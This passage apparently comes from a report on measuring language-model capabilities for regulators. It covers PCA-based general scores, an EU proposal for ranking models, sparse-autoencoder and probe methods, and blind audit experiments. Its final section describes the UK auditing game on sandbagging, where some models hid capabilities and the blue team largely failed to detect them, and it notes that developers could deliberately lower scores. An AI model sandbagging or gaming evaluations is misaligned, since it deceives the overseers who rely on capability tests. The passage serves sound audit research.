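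In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) applied PCA to models' benchmark scores. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. The three accounted for about 97 per cent of the variance. Within each family of models, such as the different sizes of Llama 2, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computation used in training. The researchers then fitted S-shaped curves to predict performance on harder tasks from the components. They call these relationships *observational scaling laws* because they are derived from existing models, without training new ones.

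Curves fitted to weaker models accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on two sets of agent tasks. Ruan and colleagues also published predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, again with good results. These forecasts are better evidence for the components than the share of variance the components explain, because the forecasts could have been wrong.

Later studies mostly confirm that one factor dominates, but they differ on how many others there are. The table includes *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026), and *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026).

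| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Factors or components found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three, with 82% of the variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Three, with about 97%; the first has nearly 80% |
| *From Benchmarks to Skills* | 60 | 44 | Eight |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One, with 75% |
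| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Five; the first has 72% of the shared variance |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | One |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Two, with over 90% |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Zhu notes that the study with eight factors used a more permissive rule than parallel analysis. The results also depend on how the scores are scaled. Kearns argues that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for model size. When Kearns fitted a new statistical model that accounts for size and puts the scores on a logistic scale, the dominant factor split into two, with 41 and 36 per cent of the shared variance. But the logistic scale alone gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so accounting for size can't be the main cause. In Zhu's data, a similar change of scale instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent.

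Developers now rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead, which explained about half of the variation in the leading factor. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations. A general score may therefore be less useful for comparing two models released in the same month than its share of the variance suggests.

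The smaller factors still carry some information. When Zhu hid each benchmark of professional or agent work and predicted it from the others, three factors explained 81 per cent of the variation, compared with 77 per cent for a simple average. This advantage disappeared with a different prediction method.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in missing benchmark scores with a median error of 4.6 points. With a model's results from just five benchmarks, they predicted the rest of its scores with a median error of 3.9 points. They warn that a predictable score doesn't make the benchmark unnecessary, because running it can still show where a model fails.

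Factors can also reflect the tests more than the abilities. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed 858 questions from six benchmarks and named its three factors quantitative reasoning, procedural commonsense and misconception resistance. Each factor was strongest for the questions from one benchmark. The factors may be three abilities, or they may partly reflect each benchmark's format and style.

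### A proposal for identifying the most advanced models

The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so regulators need a way to rank models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests ranking them by the first component. It is another of the outside studies that the Joint Research Centre published.

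They want benchmarks that are widely accepted, general, public, cheap to run and not yet *saturated*, meaning that the best models are not already close to the maximum score. They suggest six:

- MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten answer options;
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert over half an hour;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark;
- HumanEval, short programming problems;
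- small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench, which test agents on software and machine-learning work.

A regulator would run PCA on a table of existing models and publish the resulting weights. It would also choose a reference model, and any model that scored at least as high would have high-impact capabilities. The worked example uses the first four benchmarks, 33 models and GPT-4o as the reference. Hobbhahn and colleagues call that choice arbitrary. The first component accounts for 69 per cent of the variance, and the formula is

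$$\text{Score} = 2.60\,\text{MMLU-Pro} + 3.27\,\text{GPQA} + 2.30\,\text{MATH} + 1.98\,\text{HumanEval} - 5.25$$

The table applies it to GPT-4o and to Mistral Large, the model just below it:

| | GPT-4o result | Weighted | Mistral Large result | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.697 | 1.812 |
| GPQA-diamond | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.419 | 1.370 |
| MATH-level-5 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.556 | 1.279 |
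| HumanEval | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.866 | 1.715 |
| Constant | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| **Score** | | **0.98** | | **0.93** |

With unrounded weights the scores are 0.993 and 0.942, so Mistral Large falls short even though it scores eight points higher in mathematics. Four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond's 198 questions, or about two percentage points, would have put it over the threshold. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite evidence that scores can change by one to three points when testers repeat a run. The proposal calls for averaging three runs on this benchmark, which would reduce this variation but not eliminate it.

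PCA adds very little here. The four benchmarks contribute almost equally to the formula, and a plain average of their results picks out the same nine models. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer a simplified version with roughly equal weights, which would be much easier to explain to a company on the wrong side of the cutoff.

To save money, developers would test in stages. A model that scored below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro would need no further tests. Only models that then scored at least 40 per cent on GPQA-diamond and 45 per cent on MATH-level-5 would take the remaining tests. These percentages are illustrative. The regulator would review the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months.

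### How robust the ranking is

The study tests the ranking with Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs that stay in the same order minus the share that switch. A value of 1 means an identical ranking.

| Change | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points | 0.97 |
| Random noise with a standard deviation of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91 to 0.93 |
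| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80 to 0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

Hobbhahn and colleagues consider this robust enough for practical purposes, which seems fair for the ranking as a whole. Removing MMLU-Pro, for example, changes the order of only 23 of the 528 pairs. But the models in the table range from Llama 2 to o3-mini, and almost any method would rank those two correctly. The tests don't show how often a model near the threshold would get a different verdict, which is what a developer would care about.

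The underlying data also contain obvious errors, as expected in a proof of concept that the team says has "many known failures". DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before it could answer. Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, is listed at 73.3 per cent on MATH-level-5, far above GPT-4o. This figure may be one of the missing results that the team filled in statistically. These errors also affect the other models' capability measures, because the weights are calculated from the whole table.

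DeepSeek-R1's score was an accident, but a developer could produce a low score on purpose to avoid the extra duties. The proposal would forbid training on the test questions to raise or lower a score, and would rely on statistical checks and whistleblowers to detect violations. It specifies the test procedure in detail to leave developers less room to use poor prompts. If the regulator got better results with the method a developer claimed to have used, the regulator's results would count. The proposal also assumes that developers will avoid low scores because customers read them too.

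Auditors could also check a benchmark score by predicting it from the model's other results. A score 20 points below the prediction would be a good reason to rerun the test, though the model might simply be weak in that area. The check would fail if the developer lowered all the scores together.

### Dangerous skills and saturated benchmarks

None of the four benchmarks in the worked example tests computer intrusion, so a model could learn to take over company networks without any change in its score. Adding a cyber benchmark would help only a little, because in a plain average of five benchmarks, a rise from 10 to 60 per cent on that benchmark alone raises the average by 10 points, the same as a 10-point rise on all five.

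The Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale of general capability. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that this index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch AI added 34 to build a separate cyber index. An early version of the cyber index showed Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Some observers had thought the two models roughly equal, partly because many of the tests they first used were nearly saturated.

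Saturation also makes PCA less reliable. In the European example, the four best HumanEval results lie between 93.9 and 97.0 per cent, so the benchmark hardly separates the leading models. If the table contained only those models, the standard deviation $s_i$ would be tiny. Since the formula divides by $s_i$, one or two lucky answers could change a model's score considerably.

Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. To handle this, its index links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Like ADeLe, the index uses a logistic curve, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' results.

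New kinds of model can change the factors as well. Krakauer found that the first component's share on four benchmarks fell from 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared. Four models are far too few to establish a trend, but adding just DeepSeek V3 to a separate analysis with five benchmarks noticeably changed the weights. A threshold based on old weights could therefore be unfair to a new kind of model.

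### Claims that a general score can support

A general score works well for ranking models if testers ran the same benchmarks in the same way and the gap between scores is larger than the error. It can also show that a model has reached the level of a named reference model, which is close to what the Act's definition requires. But the reference has to stay current, because a threshold set at GPT-4o would now admit many models that are far less capable than the most advanced ones. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. The index fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which beat GPT-4o in the European example, at 130.

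Claims about the size of a gap are weaker, as with ADeLe scores. Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to be equally impressive anywhere on its scale. The paper *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that modelling assumptions determine the intervals, as they do for IQ.

A general score can't establish whether a model has a particular skill. A high score is a good reason to test for dangerous abilities, since many of them probably improve as general capability does. Those tests are still worth running when the score is low, because a highly specialised model can score low on Epoch AI's index and still be very capable in its own field. An auditor who relied on the index alone could miss a model built to break into networks.

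## Reading capabilities from a model's internal representations

Question sets, agent tasks, ability scales and general scores all measure a model by its output, so they can't reveal an ability that nobody tested. Some researchers therefore look for capabilities in a model's *internal representations*, the numerical activations it computes between its input and its output. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each layer produces a list of 4,096 numbers for every token. An auditor needs white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations, to read these numbers.

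### Four methods

A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one property from the activations. Researchers collect texts labelled "yes" or "no" for that property, run the model on each text, and record the activations at one layer, often only for the last token. The probe learns a weight for each number in the list and computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, $w$ the weights, $b$ a constant and $p$ the estimated probability of "yes". Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained probes for 113 such properties, including whether a newspaper headline came from the front page and whether a sentence is grammatical. They scored each probe on new examples by its AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in the ADeLe study.

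Training a probe requires choosing a property in advance, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) produces its own list of properties. Researchers first tried to interpret single neurons, but many neurons respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) mentions one that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more features than it has neurons, so it spreads each feature over many neurons.

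An SAE is a separate network that tries to undo this mixing. Its encoder turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and its decoder uses $z$ to reconstruct $h$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_i z_i$. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity so that most entries of $z$ are zero for any token. Newer designs such as TopK drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest entries. Each position in $z$ is a *feature*, and the full set is the SAE's dictionary. The output for each token is a short list of active features and their strengths. A language model then names each feature based on the passages in which that feature was most active.

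Neither method shows that a feature affects what the model does. *Activation patching* tests this by copying activations from one run of a model into another and seeing whether the output changes. Delisle and Tan (2026) used it in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* to study how models choose between "is" and "are". They replaced the values of five SAE features in one sentence with the values from a sentence whose subject differed in number. The patch succeeded if the model switched to the other verb. As a control, they also patched from a sentence in which only a noun other than the subject had changed, and this patch had to leave the model's preference the same.

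The fourth method compares a model before and after further training. Researchers give both versions the same texts, express both sets of activations in the same dictionary, and list the features that have become more or less active. The dictionary has to be shared because two SAEs trained separately on the same unchanged model differ in many of their features. A *crosscoder* learns a single dictionary for both sets of activations at once. The list is mainly useful for deciding where to look. If features related to software flaws have become more active, an auditor has good reason to repeat the cyber tests. Even if no features have become more or less active, the new version could still be better at intrusion, since the training may have changed how the model uses the features it already had.

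### Present, used and able

These methods can support three different findings, which people often confuse.

| Finding | Evidence for it | How it might look for a network attack |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations | A probe or an active feature | A probe can tell from the activations whether the program the model is reading has a security flaw |
| The model uses the information | Patching | Changing that part of the activations changes which program the model attacks |
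| The model can complete the task | A task test | The model takes over the network |

None of these findings implies the next. A probe may detect information that the model computes but never uses to produce its output. A model may also use information about security flaws to choose a target, then fail because it can't plan the next thirty steps.

A probe may score well without detecting the property it was trained on. For one of the 113 tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated human text from ChatGPT text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space, so the feature had little to do with who wrote the text.

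Failures are also hard to interpret. A probe can miss information because it reads one layer, often at one token, and detects only what a weighted sum can extract. An agent can also use information that isn't in its activations until it looks it up. A patch may fail because the researchers chose the wrong features. Delisle and Tan's patches never succeeded on GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B when the five features came from the top 50 in a standard importance ranking. With a corrected ranking, they succeeded 9.0, 31.9 and 4.2 per cent of the time, respectively. The models were the same in both cases, so the failures were not evidence about their grammar.

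### Competency Gaps

Competency Gaps is the clearest attempt to describe capabilities in terms of a model's own features. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) breaks down a model's ordinary benchmark results by SAE feature. The first version, released in December 2025, covered two models, and the June 2026 revision covers five.

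For each question, they add up a feature's activity over all the tokens and divide by the number of tokens, so that long questions don't count for more. The model's performance on feature $c$ is then an average of its scores, weighted by how active the feature was:

$$\text{performance}(c) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, a_{ci}}{\sum_i a_{ci}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's score on question $i$, from 0 to 1, and $a_{ci}$ is the feature's average activity on that question. An invented example with three questions shows the effect of the weights:

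| Question | Activity of the feature | Model's score | Activity × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **1.0** | **2** | **0.2** |

The model's plain accuracy is 2/3, but its performance on this feature is only 0.2/1.0 = 0.2, because it failed the question on which the feature was most active. Question 3 doesn't count. With several benchmarks, the method takes the plain average of the feature's scores on those in which it is active. A feature with a score of almost zero is called a "model gap".

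The method also measures how well a benchmark covers each feature by dividing the feature's total activity in the benchmark by the average total across features. A coverage of 1 is therefore average for that benchmark. Features with almost no coverage across the whole suite count as missing.

Bohacek and colleagues applied this to Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The largest has about eight billion parameters. The main suite has ten benchmarks: two of factual accuracy (Vectara and Natural Questions), two of mathematics (GSM8K and MATH), four of reasoning (AGI Eval, LogicBench, Social IQA and WinoGrande) and two of social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs). They also scored Llama on human preferences from Chatbot Arena, and Qwen3-4B on SWE-Bench, Terminal-Bench, MMLU, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam.

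For Llama, the whole suite did not cover 314 features, slightly under 1 per cent of the dictionary. Their labels include "The assistant explaining why it needs more information" and "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". Every individual benchmark except Vectara left out at least 30 per cent of the features, though a mathematics test has no reason to cover most of them. More tellingly, AGI Eval, a reasoning test, did not cover a feature for the thorough and objective assessment of evidence.

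Llama performed best on features related to coding and to offering help. The features it did worst on included those for politely refusing requests, historical dates, palindromes and the addition sign.

### Why a low score may reflect hard questions

Llama 3.1 8B can add, so its score on the addition sign is most likely low because the sign tends to appear in difficult mathematics questions. Bohacek and colleagues call this the "hard-question confound". A feature can get a low score because the model lacks an ability, or because the feature happens to be active on the hardest questions.

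In the example with three questions, suppose that similar models get question 1 right 10 per cent of the time and question 2 right 90 per cent of the time. Their expected score on the feature is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26, so a score of 0.2 is unremarkable. If similar models get each question right 90 per cent of the time, the expected score is 0.9, and a score of 0.2 suggests a real weakness. The published method does not correct for question difficulty, and the paper leaves this to future work. ADeLe's demand levels could supply the difficulty ratings.

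A question also activates many features at once, and the formula lowers the score of all of them when the model fails. The worst-performing features for Qwen3-4B include "prepositions" on SWE-Bench and "Punctuation" on MMLU, though difficulty with prepositions is unlikely to be why the model failed to fix software.

The low scores for polite refusals are also hard to interpret because none of the ten benchmarks mainly tests whether a model refuses improper requests. Features about refusals and professional boundaries were among the least covered, so Llama's scores on them come from slight activity on questions about other things. This gives no reason to think that Llama is bad at refusing. For three of the other models, the paper lists only features that were active in at least five benchmarks and 50 questions, which should remove the weakest cases.

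### How far the validation goes

Bohacek and colleagues tested the method by checking whether it finds weaknesses that other tools had already found. One of these tools, AutoDetect, sorts tasks into 116 categories of mathematics, coding and instruction-following. It had found weaknesses in 43 categories for Llama and 43 for Gemma. Competency Gaps recovered 42 of the 43 for Llama and all 43 for Gemma.

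But Competency Gaps also reported weaknesses in 73 other categories for each model, bringing the total to 115 of 116 for Llama and all 116 for Gemma. A method that flags every category will always recover the known weaknesses. The comparison with garak, a tool that tests models for vulnerabilities, has the same flaw. Of the 11 categories compared, Competency Gaps flagged all 11 for Gemma and nine for Llama. Those nine included all three that garak found weak, but nine categories picked at random would do so about half the time.

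The number of individual gaps is also suspiciously large. For Gemma, the paper reports more than 10,000 outside either tool's categories, out of about 16,000 features. A score of almost zero would mean the model failed nearly every question on which the feature was active, so these counts presumably use a looser cutoff than the formal definition.

A small experiment on Qwen3-4B provides more direct evidence. The model had scored poorly on a feature labelled "Foreign languages, names", so the researchers wrote a logic problem about two people and ran it ten times without names and ten times with the names Omar and Mahmoud. The model was right eight times without names and three times with them. If the names made no difference, a drop at least this large would occur about 3 or 4 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. But the researchers used only one problem and didn't try names like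 Tom and James, so adding any names might have had the same effect. The experiment does show that an auditor should use a low score to design a further test.

Llama's performance scores were fairly steady, with a standard deviation of 0.014 over 100 repetitions that each dropped a random fifth of the questions. The researchers also replaced Llama's activations and SAE with Gemma's, while keeping Llama's benchmark results, and found similar themes among the best and worst features. They take this as a sign of robustness. It also suggests that the features mostly describe the questions, since another model's features give similar results. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) look for fine-grained differences between models without needing the models' own activations. They train an SAE on text embeddings combined with the models' output probabilities.

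The method's findings about benchmarks are easier to trust than its findings about models, because anyone can check them by reading the questions. On SWE-Bench, it found very little coverage of compilers and computer security, and none of the benchmark's twelve software projects is in either field. On MMLU, it found gaps on the Arab Spring and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed that the benchmark had no questions on either.

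*Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) reports further support for this use. The team treats each active feature as a "micro-capability" and calls a benchmark redundant if a few of its questions already activate most of its features. To check this against actual scores, the team measured how few questions would still rank 26 model checkpoints in the right order. The two measures of redundancy had a rank correlation of about 0.85 across 17 benchmarks. MATH activates 63 per cent of the features active in GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, while GSM8K activates only 10 per cent of those active in MATH. The team concludes that a suite with MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That may be reasonable for ranking models, but an auditor who wants to know whether a model makes mistakes in simple arithmetic should keep GSM8K.

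### Whether sparse autoencoders beat simpler probes

If SAE features match the concepts a model uses, they should make good inputs for a probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each property, they selected the SAE features that differed most between "yes" and "no" examples and trained a probe on them. They then tested whether a researcher who already had five ordinary methods would benefit from adding SAE probes. They assumed the researcher would pick the method that did best on validation data, and they scored that method on separate test data.

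With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 properties, and average performance fell slightly. The team then tried conditions in which good features should help more: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test texts that differed from the training texts. SAE probes gave no consistent gain in any of them.

Earlier work at Anthropic found a small advantage for SAE probes. Kantamneni and colleagues partly reproduced it by letting the SAE probes use every token while the ordinary probes used only the last one. The SAE probes then won on 19.6 per cent of datasets, up from 2.2 per cent. When the ordinary probes could use every token too, the figure fell to 8.7 per cent.

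In one more favourable result, a single feature that was active on ungrammatical sentences often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a well-known grammar dataset, and on inspection the feature was often right. A vote by three language models suggested that about 25 per cent of the labels were wrong. On the sentences that appeared mislabelled, the feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the original labels. But an ordinary probe could also reveal that many labels were wrong.

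The researchers describe their study as one data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. They also note that another group found SAE probes did better than ordinary probes on safety-related texts, though only against ordinary probes that read a single token. For an auditor who knows what to look for, an ordinary probe takes fewer resources and is usually at least as good. The main argument for SAEs is that they may find things nobody had thought to look for, which these experiments tested only in passing.

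### Whether the features and labels mean anything

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can distinguish a good SAE from a partly random one. They fixed either the encoder or the decoder at random values, or kept the decoder close to its random starting point, and trained the rest as usual. The partly random SAEs scored almost as well as normal ones on how well the labels predicted activity (0.87 against 0.90) and on probing with a few features (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on making targeted edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72).

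The result means that good scores on these tests can't certify that the features of normal SAEs are meaningful. It doesn't prove that those features are meaningless, because these SAEs were only partly random and training could adapt the rest.

The team also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others, to count how many an SAE recovered. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. The SAEs found almost exclusively the most common features. If SAEs behave the same way on real models, they would be likely to miss a rare and dangerous skill, so failing to find a feature for it is very weak evidence that the model lacks the skill.

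A feature's label can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified Italian places with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature, labeled as detecting mentions of living rooms, had an AUC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French. When the team translated "living room" into other languages, the feature was always less active than on the English phrase, and it wasn't active at all on the French one. An auditor who trusted the label would have concluded that the French text didn't mention living rooms.

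Other features carry over better. *Qwen-Scope* describes a detector for toxic language that checks whether any of a few chosen features is active. Its F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) was above 0.90 in English. The English features also worked for many of the other 12 languages tested, especially in the larger of two models.

### Features that change between training runs

Two SAEs can be trained on the same model and data, with the same design, and differ only in their random initialization. If SAEs find the features a model uses, the two dictionaries should match except in the order of their features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other. They counted a pair as the same feature if its encoder directions and its decoder directions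 each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

On Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30 per cent of features matched between runs. On Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, 42 per cent matched, and after nine runs about 35 per cent of features still appeared in just one run. Some of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, so any single run probably misses some meaningful features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete list of the features a model uses.

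Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model, and found that features reappeared about 75 per cent of the time on average, with most appearing in nearly every run or almost none. They then removed features from the SAE's reconstruction and patched the result into the model. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to trivial things such as punctuation and fragments of words.

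They found that the unstable features as a group covered much the same region of the activations in every run, but each SAE divided that region differently. An auditor could therefore keep only the features that recur. A new dictionary they built from the most stable features across several pooled runs reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one.

More training data also makes features more stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared small training runs with one on 500 million tokens. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of features strictly matched those from the large run after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens already preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, so checking only the predictions would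 not have revealed that the features were still changing.

### Massive activations

In November 2026, Delisle and Tan reported a fault in the features auditors are most likely to choose. In many models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, and these outliers can make the first principal component of the activations account for up to 99.9 per cent of the variance.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct this component from many different combinations of features, and each training run produces a different one. The features involved make up only about 1 per cent of the dictionary, but removing any of them upsets the balance among the others and harms the model's predictions. They therefore rank highest when features are ranked by how much harm their removal causes. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen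 at random.

This is consistent with the findings of Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared random samples of stable and unstable features. Stable features can matter more on average even when the highest-ranked features are a small group of unstable ones.

The same component inflates the usual measure of reconstruction quality. If $w$ is its share of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

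$$\text{error on everything else} \approx \frac{\text{reported error}}{1 - w}$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAE explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance. But most of what distinguishes one text from another would be outside the first component, where the SAE failed to explain 33 per cent of the variance, about 890 times the reported error.

Delisle and Tan fix the problem by subtracting the first component before training the SAE and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in another run from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. With an existing SAE, excluding features aligned with that component from the ranking was enough to raise the share to 77.5–96 per cent. The problem also affected crosscoders, so it matters for comparisons before and after training.

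The two Gemma 2 models had stable top features even before the repair, and 95 to 100 per cent of top features recurred in SAEs trained with the original activity penalty in every model tested. But even with the repair, only 44 to 68 per cent of all features in a dictionary recurred.

### Learned features and human categories

The human-defined categories in the EU's code of practice overlap, have no units and vary widely in breadth. Learned features could be better because they come from the model itself, but they have different weaknesses.

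| | Human-written categories | Learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Who names them | Experts and officials, before any test | Usually a language model, after the SAE is trained |
| Whether they are stable | They stay the same until someone amends the list | About 30 to 75 per cent recur in another run in most of these studies |
| Whether they transfer between models | The same words apply to every model | Broad themes do, but individual features need matching |
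| How a regulator could use them | To require tests and reports | To find gaps in the tests |

The two are not fully independent, because the language model that names the features learned its vocabulary from people, and people or another language model must then decide which of the thousands of features matter. When Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model which of Gemma's features were relevant to each benchmark, it chose between 8 and 53 per cent of them, depending on the benchmark.

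The hardest problem for a regulator is that features do not transfer reliably between models, or even between layers of one model. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate SAE for every layer of every model it covers, so feature 6159 in one SAE has no connection with feature 6159 in another. Llama's feature for explaining how long something takes corresponds only loosely to a broader feature in Gemma for dates and sequences of numbers. Ghosh and colleagues cite evidence that the spaces features span are similar across language models, which may eventually make matching easier. For now, a rule that limited a particular feature would apply only to one layer of one model, and only with one SAE. A developer who trained the SAE could also retrain it until the unwelcome feature disappeared.

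A regulator could still use features without writing them into law. The legal category would remain "offensive cyber capabilities", and the regulator could ask whether the developer's tests activate the model's features for computer security, compilers and network protocols. If they don't, the developer would have to add tests that do. The regulator should ask for results from at least two SAE runs, and for examples of the text behind each label. A missing feature shouldn't excuse a developer from testing, because the SAE may have failed to find it. Experiments on models whose hidden properties the experimenters already know could test whether auditors who use such tools catch more than those who don't.

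## Testing audit methods on models with known hidden properties

When an auditor finds nothing suspicious in a model, either there was nothing to find or the method missed it. An ordinary audit can't distinguish these cases, because nobody knows what there was to find. Researchers therefore run *blind audit experiments*. One group, usually called the red team, gives a model some property. A second group, the blue team, investigates the model without being told what the property is, and the researchers compare the blue team's findings with the truth. They call the altered model a *model organism*, by analogy with the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

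These experiments can measure an audit method's detection rate, which is how often auditors find the property in models that have it, and its false-alarm rate, which is how often they report it in models that don't. The detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate, because an auditor who reports the property in every model will detect every case.

A method's detection rate and false-positive rate don't show how likely a flagged model is to have the property. Suppose a method flags 90 per cent of the models that have the property and 10 per cent of those that don't. If half the models tested have the property, 90 per cent of the flags are correct, but if only one in 50 has it, about 16 per cent are. The red team chooses this proportion in an experiment, but nobody knows it for models on the market. Properties that arise by themselves in training may also be easier or harder to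 find than planted ones, so the measured rates apply only to planted properties.

Most of these experiments are also small. The formula for runs of failures applies here too: an auditor who tests three honest models and accuses none of them could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The auditor would need to test 59 honest models without a false alarm to bring that bound below 5 per cent.

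### The UK exercise on sandbagging

Sandbagging is the hidden property that matters most for a capability audit, because it can make a capability appear absent. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes it from a related problem, in which a model holds back on safety work such as a security review. Capability tests usually have an answer key, while someone checking a security review may have no way of knowing what it should have found.

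*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a blind exercise that AISI ran with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, and had to prove that each of those two could score at least 10 percentage points higher on at least one of the tests. The other three were honest, but the red team gave two of them odd habits that might look suspicious.

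The blue team had three or four people. They received the models' weights and test results, and a small model they knew to be honest (Llama-3.1-8B) for comparison. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. In the second, they had 80 more and could train them, but they were not told how they had done in the first. The table shows how likely they thought it was that each model was sandbagging on at least one test.

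| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many kinds of test | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges; overused double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest; overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest; sometimes switched between languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest; a copy of the comparison model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

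The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It would have got three right by calling them all honest. After the first phase it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was sandbagging. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck. Oak was sandbagging on the hacking challenges, as the team believed with 75 per cent confidence, but the team was 92 per cent confident that Oak was also sandbagging on a reasoning test, which was wrong.

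These results are better evidence about false alarms than about detection. The blue team wrongly accused all three honest models, which implies a false-alarm rate of at least 37 per cent for models like these, at 95 per cent confidence. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, which is compatible with almost any detection rate. To win, the team also had to report at least 90 per cent confidence in every sandbagging model, so it probably overstated its suspicions. In an earlier trial with simpler models, it caught one of two sandbagging models and made no false accusations.

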